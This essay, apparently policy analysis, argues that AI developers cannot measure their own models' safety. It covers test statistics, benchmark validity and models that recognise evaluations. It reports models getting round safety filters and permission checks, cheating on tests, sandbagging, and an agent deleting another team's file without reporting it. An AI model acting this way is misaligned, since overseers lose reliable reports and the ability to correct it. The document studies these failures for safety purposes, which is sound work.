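# Why AI safety quality is hard to observe even inside the developing firm

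## What it would mean for a company to know how safe its model is

A company that develops an advanced AI model has more information about it than anyone else. It has the weights (the numbers, produced by training, that make up the model), the training data, logs of users' questions and the model's answers, and a staff of testers. It still cannot say how likely the model is to cause serious harm once people use it. *Internal opacity* is the company's own lack of this knowledge, as distinct from secrecy towards outsiders. CSET, a policy centre at Georgetown University, puts the question "How safe is a given AI model?" at the core of the policy debate in *AI Safety Evaluations* and concedes that there is no perfect answer.

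Anthropic released its AI models Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026. Its *System Card* (2026) for the two models, a report on their tests, risks and safeguards, rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment (a model acting on aims its developers did not intend) as low, up from an earlier rating of very low. Anthropic attributed the change to increased uncertainty after disclosures of incidents in cybersecurity tests, so the rating rose at least partly because the company was less sure of its own assessment.

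Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, supports the rating with an argument made up of eight claims. Among them are that the models are "unlikely" to have strong covert capabilities, and that existing measures are "somewhat likely" to mitigate catastrophic harm from pervasive, unknown misalignment. Anthropic has some evidence for these judgments but no way to measure the risks directly. It lists as a limitation that the models might be better at covert action than it believes.

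### Safety quality and its parts

*Safety quality* means how likely a model is to cause or enable harm in actual use, and how severe that harm would be. Engineers in older fields define risk similarly, as severity times likelihood, and *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) urges AI testers to do the same. It reviewed 210 safety benchmarks (standard sets of test questions or tasks) and found that only 36 distinguished between levels of severity.

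Safety quality depends on the model's *capability* (what it can do), its *propensity* (what it tends to do) and the strength of its *safeguards*: filters that block certain exchanges, limits on who gets access, monitoring. It also depends on what people use the model for. A rough formula puts these together, summing over kinds of harm *i*:

$$H = \sum_i n_i \, p_i \, c_i \, (1 - s_i) \, v_i$$

Here $n_i$ is how often an occasion for harm $i$ arises, $p_i$ the chance that the model attempts it or goes along with it, $c_i$ the chance that the attempt would succeed, $s_i$ the share of such attempts that the safeguards stop, and $v_i$ the severity. The formula is not a practical way to compute $H$, because the real quantities are not independent (attackers look for gaps in the safeguards). But it does show how little we can learn about $H$ from any one factor.

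*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that showing a system can complete a task is weak evidence of when it will attempt the task. Good propensities don't establish that a model is safe either. According to *Section 4a*, a summary of part of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic called that model the best-aligned it had released and also the one that likely posed the greatest alignment-related risk. Both can be true because harmful actions had become rarer, but a more capable model can do more damage when one occurs.

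The same model can be released with different safeguards. Fable and Mythos share identical weights, including in the versions announced in Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Fable has extra safeguards in biology and cybersecurity and is open to everyone, while vetted organisations can apply for Mythos. Safety quality therefore differs between the two even though the weights are the same, and a company can say how safe its model is only for a specified set of safeguards and users.

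Anthropic's evidence on capability, propensity and safeguards is uneven. To assess capability, it asked experts to rate how much Mythos 5.1 would help a weapons developer, on a scale from 0 to 4. Two chemistry experts judged it comparable to a knowledgeable expert, and a third gave it 0. To assess propensity, it used internal monitoring, which caught the model working around safety filters or permission checks in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions. That rate excludes undetected cases, which are the worry. On safeguards, Anthropic wrote that it had found no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak (a way of talking the model past its restrictions), but that finding depends on how hard and cleverly the testers looked.

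### Five requirements for a usable measure

Executives who wanted to steer by a measure of safety quality would need it to have five properties:

- *validity*: the number tracks harm in actual use, and not something that merely resembles it
- *coverage*: it takes in the ways the model could do harm, including ones nobody listed beforehand
- *precision*: its margin of error is small enough to tell an acceptable model from an unacceptable one
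- *timeliness*: it arrives before the decision it should inform
- *comparability*: a higher number for one model than for another means the same thing each time

Revenue does well on all five criteria. A company wants to know how much money came in, and its accounts record that for every product, every month, in one unit. A factory's defect rate does slightly less well. Inspectors measure a sample of parts against a drawing and infer the rate for the whole batch, and they can miss a fault the drawing didn't anticipate. Still, the parts come off one stable process, so the sample resembles what the factory ships. AI developers have no complete specification to test against, and their test prompts may be very different from what users send next month.

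The nearest thing to a defect rate in AI safety is the refusal rate, the share of harmful requests that a model declines. A company can measure it quickly and cheaply before release, so it is timely, but its validity is poor. *Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?* (2026) reports that harmful requests put directly to the model GPT-6-Luna succeeded 2.7% of the time, although the model explicitly refused only 46% of them. DrugAgent, a research agent running on the same model, refused just 8.7%, but harmful requests succeeded less often, at 1.3%. Anyone judging by refusals alone would have thought the agent far less safe than the model. The two measures can also agree. With GPT-5.2 under an automated jailbreaking method, a different agent raised refusals from 10% to 40% and cut harmful successes from 56% to 36%. A company looking only at refusals would not know whether the two measures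 agreed for its own system.

Developers have also changed what they train for. OpenAI trained o3 to refuse harmful requests, but it trained GPT-5 Thinking to give what *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) calls safe completions, which are safe outputs that may or may not be refusals. If safety is measured by refusals, a harmless partial answer counts as a failure.

Safety tests also have poor coverage. Refusal tests cover what users ask for, so they miss what an agent does on its own initiative. Yu and colleagues found that 81% of safety benchmarks evaluate only predefined, known risks. Testers may also leave out part of the deployed system. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reported that the model, working as an agent, refused malicious requests at the lowest rate of the models compared. Anthropic ran that test without the extra safeguards it applies in production,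 so the result is much less informative about the product than about the model.

On precision, *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) cites a review by Bean and colleagues of 445 articles on benchmarks, only 16% of which used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Imprecise scores can make rankings unreliable. For example, on the older version of a virology test that Anthropic uses, Claude Opus 5 scored 0.59 and Claude Mythos 5 scored 0.56. On an updated version, they scored 0.55 and 0.59, which reverses the order. Anthropic does not consider the differences meaningful. That seems right, but it means the test cannot rank those two models.

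Even with an exact refusal rate, a company would need to account for how common each kind of request is. Yu and colleagues propose multiplying the share of requests a model fails to refuse by their prevalence in real conversations. Claude 3 Haiku, a much older Anthropic model, refused 97.8% of self-harm requests and 84.8% of sexual ones. With prevalences of 0.05% and 5.93%, the formula gives about one unrefused request in 90,000 queries for self-harm and one in 110 for sexual content. (The paper gives roughly one in 800 for sexual content, which does not follow from its own inputs.) The model failed to refuse sexual requests about seven times as often as self-harm requests, but after adjusting for prevalence, the estimated number of unrefused requests is about 800 times as high. This calculation does not account for severity.

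In *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026) examined whether safety scores are comparable across models, using four datasets of harmful requests from HELM Safety, a public benchmark suite. On three of them, almost every model passed almost every item, with average pass rates between 0.92 and 0.94, so the scores barely separate one model from another. The fourth, HarmBench, had a pass rate of 0.67, and they fitted statistical models to the answers of 81 AI models on 398 of its prompts. If the score reflected a single tendency to refuse, one number per AI model should predict well which prompts it passes. The best statistical model of that kind had a prediction error of 0.322 on answers held back from the fitting. Using separate numbers for direct requests, requests inside longer scenarios and requests for copyrighted text reduced the error to 0.258. Two AI models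 with equal HarmBench scores can therefore fail on quite different kinds of request.

Counting harms after release would be more valid than any of this, but the count comes late. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that some problems may appear only in real-world use. Anthropic replaced Fable 5.1 with Fable 5.2 after ten weeks, so by the time one model's harm rate has stabilized, the company is already selling the next model.

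### The chain of observers

To influence a decision, a fact about a model's safety has to pass from the model into a test result, then to the safety team, the executives, the board and finally outsiders such as regulators and customers. It can fail to get through at any step, for three reasons. *Ignorance* means nobody knows the fact. *Loss* means someone knows it but does not pass it on, perhaps because nobody asked or because it was left out of a summary. *Concealment* means someone knows it and hides it. Internal opacity consists of ignorance and loss. Concealment is also a serious problem, but investigators can address it with a subpoena or through a whistleblower, neither of which helps when there is no information to hand over.

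An *evaluation*, the instrument at the first link, is a planned test of what a model can do or tends to do. The main problem at this link is ignorance. Anthropic tested how well Mythos 5.1 could conduct a covert influence campaign, and a variant without safeguards scored in the range associated with one of the company's risk thresholds. Anthropic classified the result as inconclusive because the test appeared saturated (so easy that it could not separate strong models) and used simulated targets instead of people. A model may also recognise that it is being tested and behave differently. If a model underperformed on purpose, this would look like concealment, but it would be ignorance on the company's part because no person would know.

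A safety team can receive a test score unaltered and still not know how safe the model is. Anthropic has a test of whether a model can design DNA fragments that slip past the screening of gene-synthesis companies. The automatic grader may reject valid designs and pass ones that would not work biologically. The company doubts that the results are a meaningful proxy and plans to drop the test. Similarly, a company that has logged a harmful act but never read the log does not know about the act.

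Information is more easily lost between the safety team and the executives, because somebody has to shorten the findings. The system card for Mythos 5.1 contains a mild example. In the detailed section on biology tests, Anthropic concluded that the model's capabilities "may cross" its threshold for meaningful help with known weapons. In the executive summary, it judged that the model has those capabilities, with some uncertainty. The summary's stronger wording errs on the side of caution, and Anthropic applied the matching protections anyway. The card for the preceding models, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, contained a clearer error. Its executive summary gave alignment risk as "low" where the body had "very low", and Anthropic (2026) corrected the summary on 25 June. Both discrepancies are harmless, but they are visible only because Anthropic published the summary together with the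 full text, and a board that receives only a summary cannot compare the two.

Most companies also have a *safety framework*, a published policy on which risks the company tests for and what it will do at each level of risk. Anthropic's is its Responsible Scaling Policy, and a second document covers its legal duties in California and the European Union. A framework sets out how executives should respond to findings, but it cannot produce them. *The Conscience Fallacy* (2026) objects that the developer selects the risk categories, sets the thresholds and then judges its own mitigations sufficient. The objection applies even to an honest developer, which can still reach the wrong answer if it lacks the facts.

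Secrecy itself comes in only at the last step, between the company and outsiders. Anthropic redacts parts of its published risk report, which limits what outsiders learn but not what the company knows. Outsiders can also add to the company's knowledge. OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing* describes independent evaluations, reviews of the company's methods and probing by subject experts. But Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reports that outside testers sometimes get days instead of weeks with a model before its release, through a single connection with usage caps. Other outsiders work only from published documents. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* compares the transparency and verifiability of system cards from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and states that it does not evaluate the models.

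### A good that the seller cannot judge either

Economists sort goods by when buyers learn their quality. *The Economics of Credence Goods* (Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter) gives petrol as an example of an ordinary good, whose characteristics are well known; clothes as a search good, which buyers inspect first; and wine as an experience good, whose quality buyers learn by drinking it. In 1973 Michael Darby and Edi Karni added the *credence good*, whose quality the buyer often cannot judge even after use. Repairs and medical treatment are the usual examples. *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* (Dulleck and Kerschbamer, 2006) describes a customer who has paid the bill and still wonders whether the work was necessary or was done at all.

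AI safety fits this description for the buyer. A customer whose chatbot has behaved well for a year has learned almost nothing about the risk of a one-in-a-million catastrophe. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) argues that consumers who cannot assess a system's risk cannot adjust what they will pay for it and are less able to pressure companies that invest too little in safety.

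The standard account fits AI developers poorly because it assumes the seller is well informed. In that account, the expert can typically observe what the consumer needs and the consumer cannot (Balafoutas and Kerschbamer, 2020). The main risk is therefore fraud, which making the expert honest would largely solve. But an honest AI developer could tell its customers everything it knew and they would still not know how safe the model was. Doctors misdiagnose too, so the difference is one of degree. However, a hospital can count outcomes over thousands of similar patients, while a developer is always selling something new, and the harms that worry people most have no track record.

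### The argument to test

If the seller cannot see quality either, there is a route by which well-meant pressure for safety could go wrong:

1. Nobody observes a model's safety quality directly, and that includes its developer.
2. The proxies for it, such as test scores and refusal rates, track it only loosely.
3. The organisation loses part of what its staff do learn before it reaches the people who decide.
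4. Outsiders who want to reward safety have to reward what they can see.
5. Effort therefore moves towards what outsiders can see, whether or not it makes the model safer.

One of these premises can be false while the others are true. The third would not apply to a company with excellent reporting lines, but that company could still know very little because there was little to report. The second depends on how loosely a proxy tracks safety, since a proxy that is wrong about individual models but right on average would still be worth rewarding.

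The step from the fourth premise to the fifth looks like the weakest. It fails if the visible work is also the useful work, as when an outside tester finds a jailbreak and the company fixes it. It also fails if people inside the company care enough about safety, or fear liability enough, to keep doing work that outsiders can't see. How far effort shifts is an empirical question. AI companies have faced this kind of pressure for only a few years, so the longer record of US accounting controls under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 is useful.

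## Why test scores do not measure safety directly

Suppose a company holds 10,000 test conversations with a new model and finds no serious failure. A short calculation shows how much that proves. If every conversation has the same probability $p$ of a serious failure, and one conversation has no bearing on the next, the chance of a clean result in $n$ conversations is $(1-p)^n$. Statisticians commonly rule out any value of $p$ that would make the clean result less than 5% likely. The cut-off is

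$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \qquad\text{so}\qquad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

If $n$ independent tests produce no failures, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about $3/n$, a result known as the *rule of three*. For 10,000 conversations without a failure, the bound is 3 in 10,000. A model with that test result could still fail 30,000 times a day if it handles 100 million conversations a day.

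The true rate could be much lower, or zero, but the test can't show that. A test of 10,000 conversations would miss a one-in-a-million failure 99% of the time, yet that failure would happen 100 times a day in use. Lowering the upper bound to one in a million would require three million conversations without a failure. Lowering it to one failure a day would require 300 million, which is three days of the company's entire traffic, with a reliable check on every conversation. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) puts typical evaluation sets at hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed models receive billions a day.

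The gap between test scores and actual safety matters mainly for harms so severe that a handful of cases would be too many. With mild harms, the company will soon learn the rate from its users.

### An old limit on testing software

Aircraft engineers faced this problem decades ago. A common target for flight-critical systems is at most one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. In 1993 Ricky Butler and George Finelli, two NASA researchers, argued that no feasible amount of testing can establish such a rate for software. By the rule of three, testing would take three billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years on one computer. They also examined a popular alternative, in which separate teams write versions of a program that vote on the output. The reliability calculation then holds only if the versions fail independently, which testing cannot establish either.

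Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached the same limit in the same year, using Bayesian statistics. Take someone who starts out with no idea of a program's failure rate and then watches it run for $t_0$ hours without failing. On the usual way of representing such ignorance, the probability that it survives another $t$ hours is

$$\frac{t_0}{t_0 + t}$$

A clean year therefore gives even odds of a second. By the same reasoning, 10,000 clean test conversations would give only about one chance in 10,000 of a day of 100 million conversations without a failure. This estimate is pessimistic, since a developer always knows something about its model. But any greater confidence has to come from something other than the test, such as knowledge of the design or experience with similar systems. Littlewood and Strigini doubted that such evidence could support claims anywhere near one in a billion.

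These results assume that the tests resemble real use and that the product stays the same. AI breaks both assumptions.

Real use can differ from a test in what people ask, whether the model recognises the test, and how many agents work together. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 AI agents on tasks where they could cheat to pass an automated check. Agents that rarely cheated alone did so most of the time after seeing a teammate's cheat, and 94% did so if the cheat had been accepted. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. A company that tested its agents one at a time would find a low rate of cheating, which could be far too low for a customer who runs them in teams. The failures would also cluster, violating the rule of three's assumption that they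 are independent.

Developers change the product by retraining models, adjusting filters and rewriting the standing instructions that a model receives before each conversation. Strictly, every such change resets the number of test conversations, $n$, to zero. Suppose a team finds one failure in 10,000 conversations and trains it away. The other 9,999 results describe the old model, and rerunning the same conversations proves less than it did the first time, because the team aimed its fix at them. In practice, a small change probably leaves most behaviour alone, so old results keep some of their value, but nobody has a good way to measure how much.

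### Forecasting failures that have not happened yet

The rule of three uses only whether the model passed each test. Jones and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, got more information from each prompt by measuring how likely it was to cause a failure. If a model gives a harmful answer to a prompt once in 1,000 tries, that prompt has an *elicitation probability* of 0.001, and the model would almost certainly pass a test that tried the prompt only once.

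They then looked at how the worst prompt gets worse as the number of prompts grows. First they turned each elicitation probability $p$ into a score, $\psi = -\ln(-\ln p)$, which rises with $p$. Let $Q(n)$ be the score that only one prompt in $n$ exceeds. Extreme value theory, the statistics of maximums, suggests that for many kinds of data the far end follows a straight line:

$$\ln\frac{1}{n} = a\,Q(n) + b$$

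They fitted $a$ and $b$ to the ten highest scores in the test set and extended the line to larger $n$.

Suppose the worst prompt in 100 has an elicitation probability $p$ of one in a million, and the worst in 1,000 has one in 100,000. This tenfold increase in the number of prompts, $n$, shrinks $-\ln p$ by a sixth. If each further tenfold increase does the same, the worst prompt in 100,000 would succeed about once in 3,000 tries, and the worst in a billion about once in 50. The company would have a warning without having seen a failure.

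The real experiments used prompts asking for instructions on making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. Forecasts of the risk across 90,000 prompts, based on 900 prompts, were within a factor of ten of the true risk 86% of the time. Over a wider range of settings, forecasts for the worst prompt were that close 72% of the time. They were too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical model. Forecasts of the chance that at least one of many conversations would produce the harmful output were off by a factor of about 20 on average when based on 1,000 test prompts.

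That is an improvement on counting passes, but the margin is still wide for a release decision, since five failures a day and 100 differ by a factor of 20. Jones and colleagues also tested the method only up to a thousandfold increase in scale, because checking it at real scale would have cost too much. More importantly, they drew the test prompts and the "deployment" prompts from the same source, and they left out attackers who adapt. The method therefore deals with the difference in scale between testing and use but does not address the difference in content. It also needs someone to name the failure in advance.

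### Whether a safety test measures safety

More tests help only if they measure the right thing. *Construct validity* is the degree to which a test measures what it is said to measure. Psychologists developed the idea for traits, such as personality, that nobody can observe directly. They check whether a test covers the whole property, whether it predicts later behaviour, and whether its results agree more with other tests of the same property than with tests of different ones. An executive most needs a safety test to predict later behaviour, but this is also the hardest to check because the harms in question are rare.

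In 2024 the usual worry was that safety tests were really measuring intelligence. In *Safetywashing* (2024), Ren, Basart and colleagues took the scores of several dozen models on 12 tests of general ability, such as mathematics and reading. They found the single dimension on which the models differed most and used each model's position on it as a capability score. This dimension accounted for about 71% of the variation among chat models. They then calculated how closely the ranking of models on each safety benchmark matched the ranking by capability, reversing safety scores where necessary so that higher always meant safer.

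| Benchmark | What it is meant to capture | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | recognising everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | giving answers people prefer | 78.7% |
| CrowS-Pairs | avoiding social stereotypes | 28.5% |
| Human-written jailbreaks | resisting attempts to get round restrictions | −31.4% |
| MACHIAVELLI | avoiding harm and power-seeking in text games | −49.9% |
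| Sycophancy | not echoing the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biology | lacking knowledge useful for weapons | −87.5% |

About half of the safety benchmarks correlated closely with general capability. For comparison, the tests of general ability had an average correlation of 67.5% with each other. Ren and colleagues used the term *safetywashing* for presenting capability gains as progress on safety.

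When a benchmark score correlates highly with capability, it is poor evidence that a company's safety work achieved anything, because a larger model would have scored higher anyway. The benchmark can still be useful, since a more capable model may make fewer harmful mistakes. Other benchmarks correlate negatively with capability, so averaging them all into one safety score would combine some properties that improve with capability and others that deteriorate.

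The formula used to measure a property can matter as much as which property is measured. A well-calibrated model is right 70% of the time when it is 70% confident. Across the same language models, accuracy had a 95.5% correlation with one standard measure of calibration, the Brier score, and a 20.1% correlation with another, the root-mean-square calibration error. The Brier score partly measures accuracy, so a company could improve its reported calibration just by building a more accurate model.

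Those models and their exact figures are long out of date. Later work has moved from capability to the wider question of what benchmarks measure. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), the review of 445 benchmark articles that found so little use of statistics, was mainly about validity. About 78% of the articles defined what they were measuring, but nearly half of those definitions were contested, and alignment benchmarks often targeted contested notions such as harmlessness. Only 53% offered any evidence of construct validity. Fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks, and 27% chose at least some of their questions because the data were easy to get. The review covered benchmarks of every kind from academic conferences, so a company's private safety tests could be better, but the public has little way to check.

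In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, 39 of them about safety, to test whether the benchmarks measure what they are supposed to. They grouped the benchmarks by intended property. Benchmarks that measure the same property, such as bias, should rank the models in roughly the same order, but for safety properties the agreement was often weak. In some cases, the format of the questions explained which benchmarks agreed better than the property did. The clearest failure was the accuracy score from BBQ, a set of questions about social bias. It ranked models more like tests of reasoning than like other tests of bias, yet it is often the only bias result in recent commercial releases.

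Two tests of "bias" may also agree weakly because each is valid for a different kind of bias. Desai and colleagues acknowledge this and treat weak agreement as a reason to investigate further. They left out tests with more than one turn of conversation, which excludes most tests of agents. Still, a board that reads "the model improved on bias" does not know which kind of bias was measured, and a different benchmark could well have shown the opposite.

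### When the benchmark and the laboratory disagree

A more direct check is to measure the outcome. Companies worry that a model could help an amateur make a biological weapon, and by 2025 leading models were outperforming experts on written tests of laboratory knowledge. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) had 153 people with almost no laboratory experience work in a laboratory for eight weeks. They gave 77 of them, chosen at random, the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous biology questions. The other 76 had the internet but no AI. The participants worked alone on harmless tasks that stand in for the steps of building a virus from its genetic sequence.

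Four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) completed the core sequence of three tasks. Written tests would have led most people to expect a different result. Experts and experienced forecasters had predicted 27% and 12%. Errors in the chat logs may partly explain the result. The models often gave wrong DNA sequences and recommended wrong reagents, and beginners may not know enough to spot such mistakes. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

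Too few people finished for the trial to reliably detect even a fairly large effect, so it does not show that the models failed to help. If AI had doubled the odds of success, the result would have had only about a 36% chance of being statistically significant. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks. In cell culture, for example, 68.8% succeeded, against 55.3% without AI. When Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks after the fact, they estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.6. The best reading is that the models helped modestly, but much less than their test scores suggested.

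A company that relied on this proxy would have overestimated the danger, but the next proxy could lead it to underestimate the danger. The trial also shows how much work a valid measure takes. It needed a laboratory, 39 four-hour sessions and independent assessors, and it still produced a wide margin of error. Anthropic and OpenAI each released a newer model before the trial ended, and the results came out six months later. The results cover models from mid-2025, so they are little help in judging what a novice could do with a current one.

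### What a ranking tells an executive

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI security startup launched on 1 December 2026, is among the most useful public sources of safety scores. One of its 17 benchmarks measures *reward hacking*, or cheating to pass a check without doing the task properly. The score is the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, at 0.8%. Two Anthropic models scored 4.1%, SpaceXAI's Grok 4.7 scored 50.9%, and Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash had the highest rate, at 62.8%.

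In an example from *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026), an agent had to free up space in storage shared by several teams. It deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using and finished without reporting it.

An executive can learn from these results that the models differ greatly, at least on tasks like these, because the gap between 0.8% and 62.8% is far too wide to be chance. Google's executives can also see that the problem is not inevitable, since their own Gemini 4 Neon scored 8.0%. Gray Swan applies the same test to rival companies and keeps the test items private, which makes it hard for developers to train on them. This is valuable because most public safety data come from the developers themselves.

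The 0.8% rate, though, comes from many runs of only 25 scenarios, so it should not be read as the chance that the model will cheat in a customer's office. Even if a model never cheated in any of the 25, and Gray Swan had picked them at random from everything customers do, we could conclude with 95% confidence only that it cheats in less than about 11% of *kinds* of situation. Repeating each scenario makes the estimate for that scenario more precise but gives no information about situations that were not tested. For the same reason, no decision should rest on the difference between GPT-6.2 Astra's 0.8% and the 1.1% of its sibling GPT-6.2 Sol.

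Cheating rates also vary with the task and the wording. Constantin (2026) reports in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* that the UK government's AI Security Institute tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks earlier in the year, and all five cheated. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) gave 22 models increasingly stern instructions not to cheat on such tasks. The sternest version cut the overall cheating rate by about three quarters, but four models cheated more when given the instructions. A model's cheating rate may be meaningful only for a particular set of tasks and instructions.

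Testers usually rely on people or another AI model to judge whether an agent cheated, but Efroni (2026) warns in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* that either can be unreliable. Efroni instead plants loopholes in the tasks so that a program can automatically detect when an agent uses one. An agent that finds a loophole other than the planted ones could still go undetected.

The score also leaves out severity. Much of the interest in it comes from the idea that small offences predict large ones, as in Cawley's (2026) headline, *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*. Some evidence supports this idea. InternetUA mentions Anthropic research in which models that learned to cheat during training went on to more serious misbehaviour. A high score is therefore a good reason to worry, but a low score is weaker evidence of safety, because a model could be honest about storage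 space and still do something dangerous for another reason.

### Running out of hard tests

Companies often argue that a model is safe because it can't do something dangerous. The argument is appealing because a model that fails every attempt at a task under good test conditions probably won't succeed at it in use either. But it depends on having tests that the model fails, and those are becoming scarce.

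METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures a model's *time horizon*, the length of task it completes half the time. Task length is the time a skilled person would need. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR reported that the horizon on its largely software tasks had grown from about an hour in March 2025 to as much as 27 hours, and was doubling about every 3.6 months. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) says that most of the tasks behind its original calculation had taken people eight hours or less. By April 2026, Lee was suggesting in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR's well-known chart of time horizons might soon be obsolete.

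Longer tasks are the obvious remedy, but they are expensive. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates the cost of 50 new tasks that each take a specialist 32 hours. Having two people attempt each task to time it would take at least 3,200 hours of work and could easily cost more than a million dollars. At METR's rate of doubling, the horizon would grow from 27 to 32 hours in about a month.

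Once a model passes nearly every task in a test, the score gives only a lower bound on what the model can do. The company can no longer use the score to show that the model lacks a capability. It has to rely instead on the model's propensities and on safeguards, for which the evidence is weaker.

### Managing a risk without measuring it

Aviation and medicine also lack complete tests for rare dangers. If no patient in a 3,000-person drug trial has a certain reaction, the true rate could still be as high as one in 1,000. Regulators approve the drug and watch for reactions afterwards. Aviation authorities accept flight software based on evidence of how engineers specified, built and checked it, without a measured failure rate. Aircraft also carry backup systems, and investigators publish the causes of accidents.

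This objection is largely right. A company can reduce harm without knowing $p$, and AI developers can copy much of what these industries do. They can release a model to a few users first, monitor it, and withdraw it within minutes, which is more than an aircraft maker can do. Their logs are also far more detailed than most hospitals' records, but someone has to review them, and Anthropic has overlooked incidents in its own logs.

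But these methods took decades to develop, on products that change slowly. An aircraft type flies for many years, so the lessons of one accident apply to thousands of later flights. Engineers also understand how metal fatigues much better than anyone understands why a model misbehaves. Learning from accidents also requires surviving the first one. The comparison with aviation and medicine is encouraging for everyday harms, but it gives a company little guidance about a catastrophe that happens once, and a good score before release can't make up for that.

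A more fundamental objection is that safety is not one quantity, so the question "how safe is this model?" has no answer. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that benchmarks can rank models by ability but cannot show how much better one is than another, because a point gained at one place on the scale may be worth far more than a point elsewhere. Safety is even harder to measure, since the ranking itself depends on which harm is being tested. Google's Gemini 4 Hydrogen scored 18.6% on Gray Swan's test of reward hacking, 17.0% on sycophancy and 30.7% on "dark patterns" (manipulative design). Averaging the three would require a judgment about how bad each behavior is, which no test can supply.

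The sensible response is to replace the single number with a separate limit for each kind of harm, as many safety frameworks already do in some form. This makes the question clearer but requires more testing. Suppose a company tracks 20 rare harms, tests for each separately and finds no failures. Each upper bound of $3/n$ has up to a 5% chance of being too low, so the chance that at least one is too low could be as high as 64%. To be 95% confident in all 20 bounds at once, the company would have to raise each bound to about $6/n$ or run twice as many tests for each harm.

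## Models that recognise a test

Statistical analysis of test results relies on the assumption that a model behaves the same way in a test as in use. *Evaluation awareness*, a model's recognition that it is being tested, can make that assumption false. Volkswagen sold diesel cars whose software detected emissions tests and reduced emissions during them. Its engineers wrote that software, so somebody in the company knew that the results were misleading. If an AI model learns to do the same in training, nobody at its developer may know.

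Discussions of evaluation awareness often run together three separate claims:

- The model *can tell* a test from real use.
- The model *says so*, in its answer or in its chain of thought (the reasoning that many models write out before they answer).
- The model *behaves differently* as a result.

Only a change in behaviour biases a score. Suppose a model recognises a share $a$ of its test runs, misbehaves at a rate $r_1$ in those runs, and misbehaves at a rate $r_0$ in the others. The test then measures

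$$R = a\,r_1 + (1-a)\,r_0$$

If the model suspects nothing in real use, its true rate there is $r_0$, and the error in the measurement is

$$R - r_0 = a\,(r_1 - r_0)$$

A model that recognises every test but acts the same anyway still gets an accurate score. If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, the score makes it look safer than it is. The score can also make a model look less safe than it is, because a model may misbehave more when it takes its surroundings for a simulation where nobody can get hurt. Capability scores can likewise be too low or too high, since a model might underperform on purpose or use its knowledge of the benchmark to cheat.

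### How well models can tell

Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) measured the ability by itself in *EvalDetectBench*. They showed 12 models transcripts and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. Of the 746 transcripts, 413 came from tests, many of which developers use for their own system cards, and 333 came from public collections of real chats and coding sessions. The wording of the question affected the answers, so they wrote 20 versions and, for each model, chose up to five that worked best on a sample. A transcript's score was the share of those versions to which the model answered "test".

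They report accuracy as AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen test transcript scores higher than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect discrimination gives 1. The 12 models ranged from 0.76, for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5, to 0.89, for Claude Opus 4.6. The newest model did best in each of the Anthropic, OpenAI and Google families. All three companies have since released stronger models, which can probably distinguish test transcripts from real ones more reliably.

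A model can have a high AUROC and still raise many false alarms. In one part of the study, six models judged transcripts based on real coding sessions and called them tests in about half of their answers. Models may therefore suspect a test during ordinary work too, and then $r_0$ is not quite the true rate either. Which model had written the transcript also accounted for about 11% of the variation in the judges' scores, enough to reorder a ranking of models. All the judges found Claude Opus 4.5's conversations the most realistic.

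Asking a model outright whether it is being tested makes it consider a possibility it might otherwise have ignored. Li and colleagues therefore treat their result as an upper limit on what a model would notice unprompted. That limit holds only if the model answers honestly, which neither they nor earlier researchers had tested.

Testers can search a model's chain of thought to count how often it mentions a test unprompted. Li and colleagues cite work by Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet reasoned about being in an evaluation in up to a third of some runs. They also cite Anthropic's figures for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which mentioned tests in 20% of cases early in training and 80% later. Training may have taught the model to recognise tests, or only to mention them. These counts are a lower limit on awareness, because a model can recognise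 a test without mentioning it.

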